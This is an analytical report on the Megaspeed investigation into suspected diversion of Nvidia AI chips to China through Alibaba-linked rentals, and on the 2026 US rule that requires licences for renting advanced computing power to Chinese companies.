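Megaspeed started in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of the Chinese games company 7Road. Tom's Hardware, summarising a New York Times investigation, describes 7Road as a gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors. The Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) went further, calling it government-owned in a letter to the Commerce Department.

The company took the name Megaspeed in March 2023, five months after the United States first restricted advanced chips. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026), a report by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle published by ABP Live.

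Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, helped split Megaspeed off from 7Road. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*, a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times, says she briefly owned it through the British Virgin Islands, then sold it in November 2023 to Swiftdata, a Singapore company about a month old. Megaspeed has subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The most important is Speedmatrix, in Malaysia, which had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of 2024.

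Who ran Megaspeed is less clear. Deutsche Welle reports that Alice Huang was managing director for only eight months in 2023. But the American government describes her as chief executive in June 2025, and Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs calls her one of the company's "key controllers" in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Singapore's police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

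Ownership matters because Nvidia would have needed American licences to sell to Megaspeed if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was headquartered in China. In December 2025 Nvidia said that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. American officials were still looking into its ownership at the time. Even if Nvidia was right, a list of shareholders would not show how much influence Alibaba had as Megaspeed's largest customer and main source of money.

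### Alibaba's deposits

Alibaba could not freely buy these chips itself, even through its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, which dates from July 2023. Apex belongs to a Cayman Islands company in Alibaba's cloud business, and its ultimate parent is Alibaba Group Holding, according to corporate filings described in The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. Alibaba Group Holding is also incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but the American rule is based on where a company has its headquarters, and Alibaba's are in Hangzhou.

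Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang in 2022, before the American controls, according to Bloomberg's account of a report in The Information. The introduction would not have been unusual at the time, but it became much more important once Alibaba could no longer buy the best chips and had to rent them.

Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed on 8 January 2024 and made a prepayment of up to nearly $474 million on 18 June. Megaspeed's first recorded imports of Nvidia chips came within days of the prepayment. Customs records from the data company Big Trade Data show 60 servers with H200 chips reaching Indonesia on 12 June and 30 servers with H800 chips entering Malaysia on 21 June. Bloomberg's source close to Alibaba said that small cloud companies like Megaspeed usually wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips, and the dates fit that practice well.

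They also suggest that Alibaba's money paid for much of the hardware. Bloomberg estimated from Malaysian and Indonesian trade records that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia products, which made it Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. That was more than a thousand times the cash it had in the year it was founded, and Megaspeed has not disclosed where the money came from.

Reuters later reviewed internal records showing $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, a fuller version of the report, describes two amendments to Apex's agreement with Megaspeed. One records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion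 for 615 computing systems, and the other an order of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, which were among Nvidia's most advanced.

Both amounts come to about $3.45 million per system. If the deposit was for the same kind of system, Apex paid roughly the full price of the hardware up front, far more than a few months' rent.

The contracts total nearly three times Bloomberg's estimate of Megaspeed's imports, but the gap does not mean that servers went missing. The records cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, including deposits and loans, so the same servers may be counted more than once. Some orders may also never have been filled, because Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

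Apex got security over Megaspeed's assets in return for its money. Bloomberg says this consisted of shares in Speedmatrix, while the filings described by The Straits Times list Speedmatrix's computer equipment and intellectual property. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* cites a Financial Times report that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business. If Megaspeed had failed, Apex could have had a claim on servers that it could not have bought without a licence, though it would probably have needed a licence to take possession of them too.

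Apex prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion, according to a Reuters source who called such deals common between data centres and their customers. They probably are common, but that does not settle whether these deals were legal. If a court accepted BIS's claim that its 2023 rule always covered rentals, a Chinese group's deposit for 615 systems would be very strong evidence for prosecutors. Megaspeed could respond by citing BIS's earlier advice on selling computing capacity.

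### The investigations, 2024 to 2026

In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave their first official chronology of the investigation. Commerce opened it in 2024 after "proactive monitoring" found suspicious activity, which the statement does not describe. In May 2025, at least four months and possibly more than a year later, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

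In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about server purchases. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said the next month that the fraud investigation had followed an anonymous tip-off and that no foreign government had requested it, according to Fortune (2025).

Singapore says it learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June 2025, when BIS agents came to check on the company. The American statement describes the visit as an enforcement action carried out with Singaporean law enforcement. Singapore calls it a voluntary check on goods already delivered, which suggests that Megaspeed could have refused. The agents questioned Alice Huang during the visit. Singapore's police interviewed her separately the same day and took away her passport.

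Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the American statement does not explain why. After the check, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The New York Times made the case public in October 2025. Cotton then wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking the department to investigate, as Cherney reported for Reuters. Cotton apparently did not know that the department had been investigating since the previous year.

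In February 2026 Singapore's police decided they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information and barred her from returning. They returned her passport on 26 February, and she left that day. The American criminal investigation was continuing, but Singapore's statement mentions no American request to keep her there. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom have been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

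Earlier in 2026, Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed office at the FBI's request. On 13 November Malaysia announced that it was investigating Speedmatrix. Ten days later BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four Megaspeed subsidiaries to the Entity List.

### Are chips missing?

The main public evidence of smuggling is a mismatch between the chips Megaspeed imported and those seen in its data centres. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the sites, according to a summary in Ben's Bites, *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Tom's Hardware reported that American officials also noticed that the imports did not match the capacity of the data centres Megaspeed had disclosed.

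Import records show that goods entered a country, but not where they went next. Tens of thousands of chips could have been in warehouses, waiting for buildings with enough power and cooling, or at sites Nvidia had not visited. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in a six-week rush that ended in May 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of the Bloomberg report. Honest buyers also had reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect that month and would have restricted exports to Southeast Asia.

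These explanations have become less convincing with time. Megaspeed earns no rental income from chips left in a warehouse. It could have ended much of the suspicion by showing investigators where the chips were, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites several times and seen nothing improper, and that its own inquiry had found no evidence of diversion. This is compatible with the mismatch, since counting the chips at one site doesn't show whether there are others elsewhere. It is odder that Nvidia was vouching for a customer it had refused to sell to for six months. It may have been cautious because Commerce had asked for its records, and it may still have had doubts despite finding no evidence.

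Police found server racks but no chips in the Indonesian search. The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026), citing a senior Indonesian official who spoke anonymously, reports that the racks seemed never to have been unpacked, which suggests that nobody had installed chips there. The official also said investigators believed that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had gone to Indonesia and that much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet.

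It is hard to believe that private jets carried more than a small part of the trade. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can weigh over 1,500 kilograms, so 20,000 chips in such racks would weigh more than 400 tonnes. Smugglers could save weight by removing the chips from the racks, but they would still need a great many flights. The empty racks are better evidence, though they show only that the chips were not where the police searched. Megaspeed also rents space in an industrial estate outside Jakarta, and it is unclear whether the police searched there too.

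### Blackwell chips in Shanghai

At the end of November 2026, Bloomberg found restricted chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Its report, published in The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, relied on loan documents. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged an Nvidia GB300 rack to a Shanghai bank for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the bank's filing gave the rack's serial number. Reporters entered the number into a public warranty database, which identified the maker as the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. In documents for another loan, a second company described a server with Blackwell chips at the same site.

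This is strong evidence that restricted chips reached China, because a borrower has little reason to invent a serial number that matches a real product. The evidence linking the chips to Megaspeed is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* reports that Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the Shanghai site in 2024 and described it as its largest data centre, without naming the country. Bloomberg had earlier found a Chinese company that used Megaspeed's branding and advertised jobs near the site that involved working on restricted Nvidia chips. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) quotes Shuoyao as saying its ties with Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

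The timing also makes Megaspeed an unlikely direct source of the GB300 rack. Server makers began delivering that model only around the middle of 2025, about when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The other server is an older model, so it could have come from Megaspeed's orders, but no one has shown that it did.

Gigabyte knows who first bought the rack and when, but it refused to tell Bloomberg, citing company policy. Investigators with legal powers could demand the answer and then question each later owner. That would probably reveal more about how the rack got to Shanghai than another visit to a data centre in Malaysia.

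### Intercepts and the spying allegation

American officials suspect that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. Proof of this would help explain why Megaspeed might have smuggled chips, but would not show that it did. CNN reported that intercepts indicated an affair between her and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent senior officials a classified memo about it. According to MeriTalk's account of the CNN report, Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not decided whether she was a spy.

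Two sources told Reuters that she was probably an intelligence asset, someone who passes on information, rather than a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the allegations, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. Beijing called them groundless and a smear. Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage.

Jensen Huang has admitted the affair, which matters to the inquiry mainly because it raises the question of whether Nvidia treated Megaspeed too leniently. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner soon after Megaspeed was founded, and the Financial Times reported that Alice Huang used her access to Nvidia to attract Chinese investors to a data-centre project in early 2025. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later. Nvidia says it is cooperating with congressional investigations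 and has formed a committee to oversee export compliance.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked on CNBC whether Nvidia had known its client and made a robust effort to prevent leaks. Nvidia says its policy is to strictly follow the government's lists of prohibited buyers. That policy would not have stopped the sales to Megaspeed, which was on none of those lists when it bought its chips.

### What Singapore and Malaysia could investigate

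Singapore's home affairs ministry says it "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". It expects companies to take such controls into account and does not condone using fraud in Singapore to get around them. Renting chips to Alibaba would therefore not be an offence in Singapore merely because it broke an American rule. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated on 24 November that Singapore was looking at whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*.

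Singapore can punish companies for lying about where their exports go. The companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and police suspect that the servers then went somewhere other than where the companies had declared. To prove that the declarations were false, investigators in Singapore need records from abroad, both from the supplier and from Malaysia.

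One supplier, the American server maker Supermicro, gave the police only limited cooperation. Singapore asked American officials for help on 7 July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September. The ministry says it has still received little help. This is awkward for Washington, which needed Singapore's help to visit Megaspeed and has the power to demand records from Supermicro. American prosecutors may have had a reason to withhold the evidence, such as protecting their own case, but neither department gave one in its public statement.

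Singapore's approach can still lead to serious penalties. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud over server purchases, which carries up to 20 years in prison per offence.

Malaysia's law has a different gap. According to the Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*, Speedmatrix could import AI chips without a permit, but exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia has required one since July 2025. Megaspeed had done most of its buying by May 2025. If it sent chips on before July, it may not have broken the permit rule, and Malaysia would have to show that someone gave customs false information.

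Malaysia's public position has hardened. In December 2025 its trade ministry said there was no clear evidence of violations, according to a summary by Crypto News Navigator. In November 2026 the ministry said Speedmatrix had "never been cleared". Both statements could be true, but the ministry probably had more reason to stress the second after the scandal broke.

### Why the listing took two years

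BIS could have listed Megaspeed much earlier. The standard for listing is low, and BIS listed Sophgo about three months after engineers found the suspect chip in Huawei's processor. Megaspeed's case was less clear, because nobody had publicly found one of its chips in China. But by the end of June 2025 Commerce had Nvidia's records and had questioned Alice Huang, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

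Trade talks with China explain much of the delay after that. Commerce added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 2026. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the department was holding back listings of the AI company DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 others it had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Listing Megaspeed alone might have annoyed Beijing less because it was Singaporean, but Apex belonged to one of China's biggest companies. Bloomberg reports that the administration had already backed away from restricting Alibaba's cloud business.

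This does not explain the months before October 2025. Prosecutors sometimes prefer regulators to wait so that a suspect does not destroy evidence, but Megaspeed knew it was under suspicion once BIS agents visited. Officials may also have thought a listing less urgent because Nvidia had cut the company off, but Megaspeed could still have bought other American equipment, and a listing would have warned other suppliers.

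Some members of Congress suspect that Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of the case, and House Democrats are investigating. The New York Times reported, according to Deutsche Welle, that the case moved to the Justice Department after an Nvidia executive contacted Commerce about it. The reported contact proves little by itself. Companies under scrutiny often contact their regulator, and sending the case to criminal prosecutors seems unlikely to help Nvidia. Officials might even have moved the case to prevent Nvidia from influencing it.

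The delay also caused an open dispute within the Trump administration. On 13 November Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had still not added Megaspeed to the Entity List. The joint statement three days later defended Commerce, praising Lutnick's leadership and citing seventeen defendants charged in six other chip-smuggling cases, but did not mention the list. On the same day BIS announced its rule on rented computing power and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it, which suggests that Commerce had lost some control over export controls.

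When the listing came a week later, Republican senator Pete Ricketts said Commerce still had to explain the delay. Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, who had written to Lutnick about it on 15 November, said much the same.

### The listing and Footnote 4

Under the listing, sending the seven companies anything subject to the EAR requires a licence, and applications face a presumption of denial. According to Bloomberg, BIS said there was a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved in smuggling. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips, and promised to challenge the listing through every legal avenue. Even if Apex never diverted chips, BIS can list a company for what it might do. But BIS has not published the findings behind its claim, so outsiders can't tell whether it has evidence about Apex itself or is inferring the risk from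 Apex's ties to Megaspeed.

BIS listed Megaspeed without Footnote 4, which it had applied to Chinese companies listed over access to advanced AI processors. Like the footnote on Huawei's entry, Footnote 4 extends a listing to many foreign-made goods that the EAR would not otherwise cover. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed buying Nvidia's AI processors, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

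McGuire seems to be wrong about the best chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already covers them worldwide. Even without the listing, a seller in Taiwan would need a licence to send a server with Blackwell chips to Megaspeed in Malaysia, but the listing means BIS will almost certainly refuse one.

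McGuire's point is stronger for less powerful equipment. If a Taiwanese company makes an ordinary network chip with American tools and the chip is outside the EAR, the company can sell it to Megaspeed without a licence. It would generally have needed one if BIS had added Footnote 4. A data centre full of AI processors needs network chips to work, though Megaspeed could probably buy Chinese ones. McGuire thought the omission could be an oversight or a deliberate choice, and BIS does not seem to have said which.

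The listing may also have a gap, because it is unclear whether the listed company is Indonesian or Malaysian. Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* lists one of them as PT Megaspeed International, and "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company. But the announcement describes the seven as operating in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and The Straits Times counts this one as Malaysian. If BIS listed only a Malaysian address, suppliers may have to work out whether the Jakarta subsidiary is covered, since the Affiliates Rule is suspended.

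None of this takes away the chips Megaspeed already has, but Malaysia's trade ministry could do more about them. It said on 24 November that it would advise the country's data-centre operators not to provide space, infrastructure or services to the seven companies. Speedmatrix rents space in other companies' buildings, so it will have nowhere to run its servers if its landlords take the advice.

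## The 2026 rule on renting computing power abroad

Alibaba could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips for its Singapore subsidiary, but it could pay Megaspeed to buy them and rent them out. On 16 November 2026, four days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over the Megaspeed affair, BIS published a rule that requires a licence for large rentals of this kind. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which binds companies while BIS collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027.

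### Why Chinese companies could rent what they couldn't buy

In October 2023 BIS adopted the ultimate-parent test for advanced chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes it as a worldwide licence requirement for sales to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo. Those countries include Russia and Iran, but the companies that rent computing power on a large scale are Chinese.

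The test stopped a Chinese group from buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the seller had to trace ownership up to the parent company in Hangzhou or Beijing. But if a Malaysian company bought the chips to rent them out, the ownership trail ended in Malaysia, wherever its customers came from. National Law Review asks why anyone would have smuggled chips when they could apparently sell the computing power to China legally. One answer is that a company with the chips in its own building doesn't depend on a provider that could cut off its access.

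BIS advised early on that selling computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, which supported this business. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited it indirectly by capping how many chips most countries could import. Four months later, the Trump administration called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and announced that it would not be enforced, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

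In its May 2025 guidance, BIS treated training models for Chinese companies as a warning sign and told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts would run around 7,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling.

The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also caused confusion about sales. The rule had moved the ultimate-parent test for the most powerful chips from one section of the EAR to another, so exporters could not tell whether BIS had suspended the test too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed in its May 2026 guidance that the test still applied, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. Although this settled who could buy the chips, it left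 the rules on renting them largely unclear.

### The threshold, in chips

The new rule requires a licence to send an advanced chip, or a server containing one, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre gives or will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". BIS decides applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

Total processing performance (TPP) is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. A data centre therefore crosses the threshold of 12 million TPP with its 758th H100, or its 95th server of eight. National Law Review estimates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are enough, or 223 of its B300s. Three full racks of B300s fall just short.

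A Chinese company with 757 H100s would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the level above which the U.S. Treasury bans American investment in a Chinese AI developer. This estimate assumes the chips run at 40 percent of their combined peak speed of about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, since training runs rarely get more than half. A threshold of 757 H100s therefore leaves room for research and modest products, but training a leading model would take too long to be worthwhile.

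The rule would easily have covered Megaspeed. One order from Alibaba's subsidiary was for 440 systems. If each was a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as the price suggests, the order was about 95 times the threshold.

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" because the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence as a low-volume order. That allowance was 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, so the new threshold is 45 percent of it. *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the allowance was meant to let most universities and research institutions order chips without difficulty. But the allowance limited what a customer could buy, whoever used the chips, while the new threshold limits only what a data centre supplies to Chinese companies. A data centre in Japan with no Chinese customers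 can buy any number of chips without a licence.

The allowance also reset each year, so a customer who used all of it for three years would have had about 5,100 H100s. The new threshold applies to the total that Chinese companies can use at any one time.

### Four data centres in Japan

BIS now applies a second test. In the introduction to the rule, it says that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China has always covered a Chinese company that is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute)" remote user of a data centre. This older control has no minimum size. The two tests can lead to different results, as these invented examples show.

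| H100s in the data centre | H100s that Chinese companies rent | Aggregate TPP rented | Older control (one Chinese company uses over half) | New control (over 12 million TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600, all by one company | 9.5 million | Licence | No licence |
| 1,500 | 700, all by one company | 11.1 million | No licence | No licence |
| 10,000 | 4,900, by ten companies | 77.6 million | No licence | Licence |
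| 100,000 | 1,000, all by one company | 15.8 million | No licence | Licence |

The ten companies in the third data centre rent 490 chips each, well under the threshold, but the new control adds up everything Chinese companies use there. If nine Chinese companies already rent 750 chips between them, renting 20 more to a tenth would push the operator over the limit.

The operator of the first data centre could escape the older control by adding 300 chips for Japanese customers. This would lower the Chinese company's share to 46 percent without changing its computing power. BIS probably chose a majority test because the test had to fit an existing rule about whom a chip is "for". The 12 million threshold makes much more sense as a limit on Chinese AI development.

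### Linked sites and indirect customers

An operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a pool of chips over several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that pool their chips and divide the work between them, even if only a digital connection joins them. Three sites that each rent 300 H100s to Chinese companies would need a licence if the operator ran them as one pool, because together they would supply 14.2 million TPP. If the operator ran them separately, each would supply only 4.7 million.

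Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Some will presumably design their networks around the definition.

A more serious weakness is that one Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, giving it 7,000 chips without putting any operator over the threshold. The company would struggle to train one large model across all ten, and if it connected them well enough to do so, BIS could argue that they were linked. But much of an AI developer's computing goes on separate experiments and on answering users' questions, which it can easily split up. BIS could notify particular suppliers that they need a licence, but it would first have to find out about all ten contracts.

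The rule also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight, it applies where a data centre serves a non-Chinese customer that trains or helps train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the rule by hiring a Thai firm to do its training.

The last of these categories could reach much further than BIS intended. For example, a South Korean developer might rent 5,000 H100s in Osaka, train a model and sell access to many companies, including a Chinese carmaker. On a literal reading, the data centre has supplied 79 million TPP "for" the carmaker, even if the carmaker accounts for only 1 percent of the developer's sales. BIS could fix this by counting only the share of computing that serves the Chinese customer. Until it does, a developer that refuses Chinese-owned customers, as Anthropic does, is a safer tenant for a data centre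 than one that accepts them.

### Which customers count as Chinese

The licence requirement depends on where a customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, but the customer checks also cover ownership and control by anyone in China. BIS says it wants to stop companies avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

Lawyers read this combination in different ways. Jones Day describes the licence requirement as covering companies owned or controlled by people in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS appears to be stretching the term "ultimate parent" to include control. The requirement's text mentions only headquarters, so the narrower reading seems right, but a cautious operator will probably follow the broader one.

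The choice between these readings matters for Manus. Its headquarters are in Singapore, but its founder, Xiao Hong, is Chinese, its largest outside investor is Tencent, and it is hiring in Beijing. On the narrow reading, Manus can rent as much computing power as it likes unless BIS decides that its real headquarters are in China. On the broader reading, the operator of the data centre it rents from would have to work out whether Xiao controls the company and whether he counts as a person "located in" China, which may depend on where he is living at the time.

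### Operators that already have Chinese customers

An operator may also need a licence for chips it has already installed, because BIS treats starting to rent out their computing power above the threshold as a transfer within the country, even if the chips don't move. WilmerHale notes that this applies to anyone in possession of the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. American cloud companies are not exempt for their data centres abroad.

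The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States because their chips were never exported, according to National Law Review. A Chinese company may therefore rent computing power in Virginia that it may not rent in Osaka, but American officials can subpoena an operator in Virginia and have no such power over a Japanese one.

Operators that were already over the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they will "face future export restrictions". An operator that applies in time could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify the prohibition such a licence would lift, so it is also unclear what law an operator would break by continuing without one. BIS probably chose to threaten future supplies because it has a weaker case for punishing rentals that started before the rule. The threat should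 still work on any operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next chips.

Applying is also risky for an operator whose main customer is Chinese, because it would give BIS evidence of what BIS considers three years of violations. BIS says that companies that broke the 2023 control, as it now reads it, "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". The operator could disclose the violations and hope for leniency, drop the customer and say nothing, or argue that the older reading was wrong. Dropping the customer would be the cheapest option for many operators, but it would not undo past violations.

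### The exception for recommender systems

A data centre doesn't need a licence if it supplies Chinese companies only with computing for commercial recommender systems and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS defines these systems as tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content.

ByteDance could rely on this exception to choose videos for TikTok users, but not to train a chatbot on the same chips. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the exception does not extend to systems that incorporate generative models. An online shop would apparently lose the exception if its recommender also wrote a sentence about each suggested product.

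BIS's reason is that recommenders do not pose the same threat to national security. That is reasonable, but it is hard to tell what a customer is running. Training a recommender and training a language model both keep thousands of chips busy for long periods, and an operator that respects its customers' privacy doesn't look at their code. An inspector could compare the number of chips with the size of the customer's business, but this would only catch a customer that exaggerated wildly.

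### Licences for five countries

The rule requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, and even for a single server. A Malaysian university that could have bought one server without a licence under the Diffusion Rule now has to apply. Suppliers' monthly reports on exempt American-owned buyers must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its quantity and TPP, and any additional end users (National Law Review, 2026).

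When reviewing an application, BIS will consider how well the country's export controls work and how much the country cooperates with American enforcement. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a worse status under the EAR. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list.

These threats give the five governments a reason to look for violations of a US rule. Malaysia had already said it would "not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). But a government may lose investment if it reports Chinese renters, and it may look cooperative if it finds none. Washington would need its own evidence to know whether a government that reports no violations has actually looked for them.

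### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale doubts that the Act authorizes every part of the rule, since a customer who rents computing power receives no goods, software or technology.

BIS itself seems to have shared that doubt, since it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the 2018 law to remote access through cloud services. Michael Lawler, the Republican congressman who introduced it, told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The House passed the bill overwhelmingly in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The Senate had not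 voted on it by November, and it will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

BIS has a better argument than this history suggests, at least for new shipments. It has long required licences for ordinary goods when the seller knows the buyer will use them for something forbidden, such as a nuclear weapons programme. A licence requirement for chips that will serve Chinese companies works the same way, because BIS controls the chips and only asks who will benefit from them.

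For chips that are already abroad, BIS has to rely on its power over in-country transfers, which the 2018 law defines as changes in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. Taking on a Chinese tenant could count as such a change even if the chips stay in the same rack. But a court might decide that the operator is still the user of the chips and the tenant is buying a service, as BIS itself used to say.

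BIS's claim about past rentals is much weaker. If the 2023 control had always covered them, BIS would have had little reason to ask Congress for the power, or to describe training for Chinese companies as a warning sign in 2025. American courts are generally reluctant to punish a company for breaking a rule that the agency had not explained. BIS could say that its older advice concerned cloud computing in general and that it wanted a clearer law to remove doubt. That is possible, but it doesn't help an operator that followed the published advice.

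A court may not decide for years. The 2018 law exempts BIS from most of the usual court review of agency rules, so a challenge would probably have to come from a company defending itself against a penalty. Most operators would rather drop a customer than end up in that position. Passing the bill would settle the question for future rentals but not for those made since 2023.

### What a supplier can find out

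If a Taiwanese manufacturer sells 200 servers to an operator in Osaka, it must obtain information about how the operator checks its customers' ownership, and be able to show this to BIS. If the manufacturer ships without a licence, it must also warn the operator that a later change of use may require one.

The manufacturer can do this fairly easily if the operator has six large tenants with published accounts. But one tenant may be a Singaporean cloud company that resells computing time to hundreds of others, and the operator sees only the reseller. Because the rule covers indirect access, the operator should ask the reseller about its customers, and the reseller should ask them about theirs, with each company relying on its customers to answer honestly.

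A supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use if a data centre won't answer its questions. This works well against refusals to answer, but not against false answers. A Chinese developer that rents through a front company in Dubai can supply a valid-looking certificate of ownership, and the manufacturer in Taiwan has no way to investigate it. Operators also have some reason not to question their customers too closely, though the EAR's definition of knowledge makes wilful ignorance a poor defence.

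Nvidia now requires its partners to sell 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese clients, according to a CNBC report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. The company has also warned chip buyers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose them and Nvidia to legal risk.

The 51 percent requirement fits BIS's reading of the 2023 control, because no Chinese company can be the main user of a data centre if Chinese companies together have only 49 percent of it. But it is nearly useless for the new control, because a partner with 10,000 H100s could meet Nvidia's requirement while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the BIS threshold.

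### Selling China the chips it may not rent

While restricting rentals, BIS also began in January 2026 to review applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. Under conditions published that month (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant must list remote users in China and several other countries.

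According to *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released data showing that the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If all of them were as powerful as an H200, which has the same TPP as an H100, their total computing power was nearly 1,200 times what a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Some of the chips may not have been delivered and some may have been weaker, but the difference is still very large.

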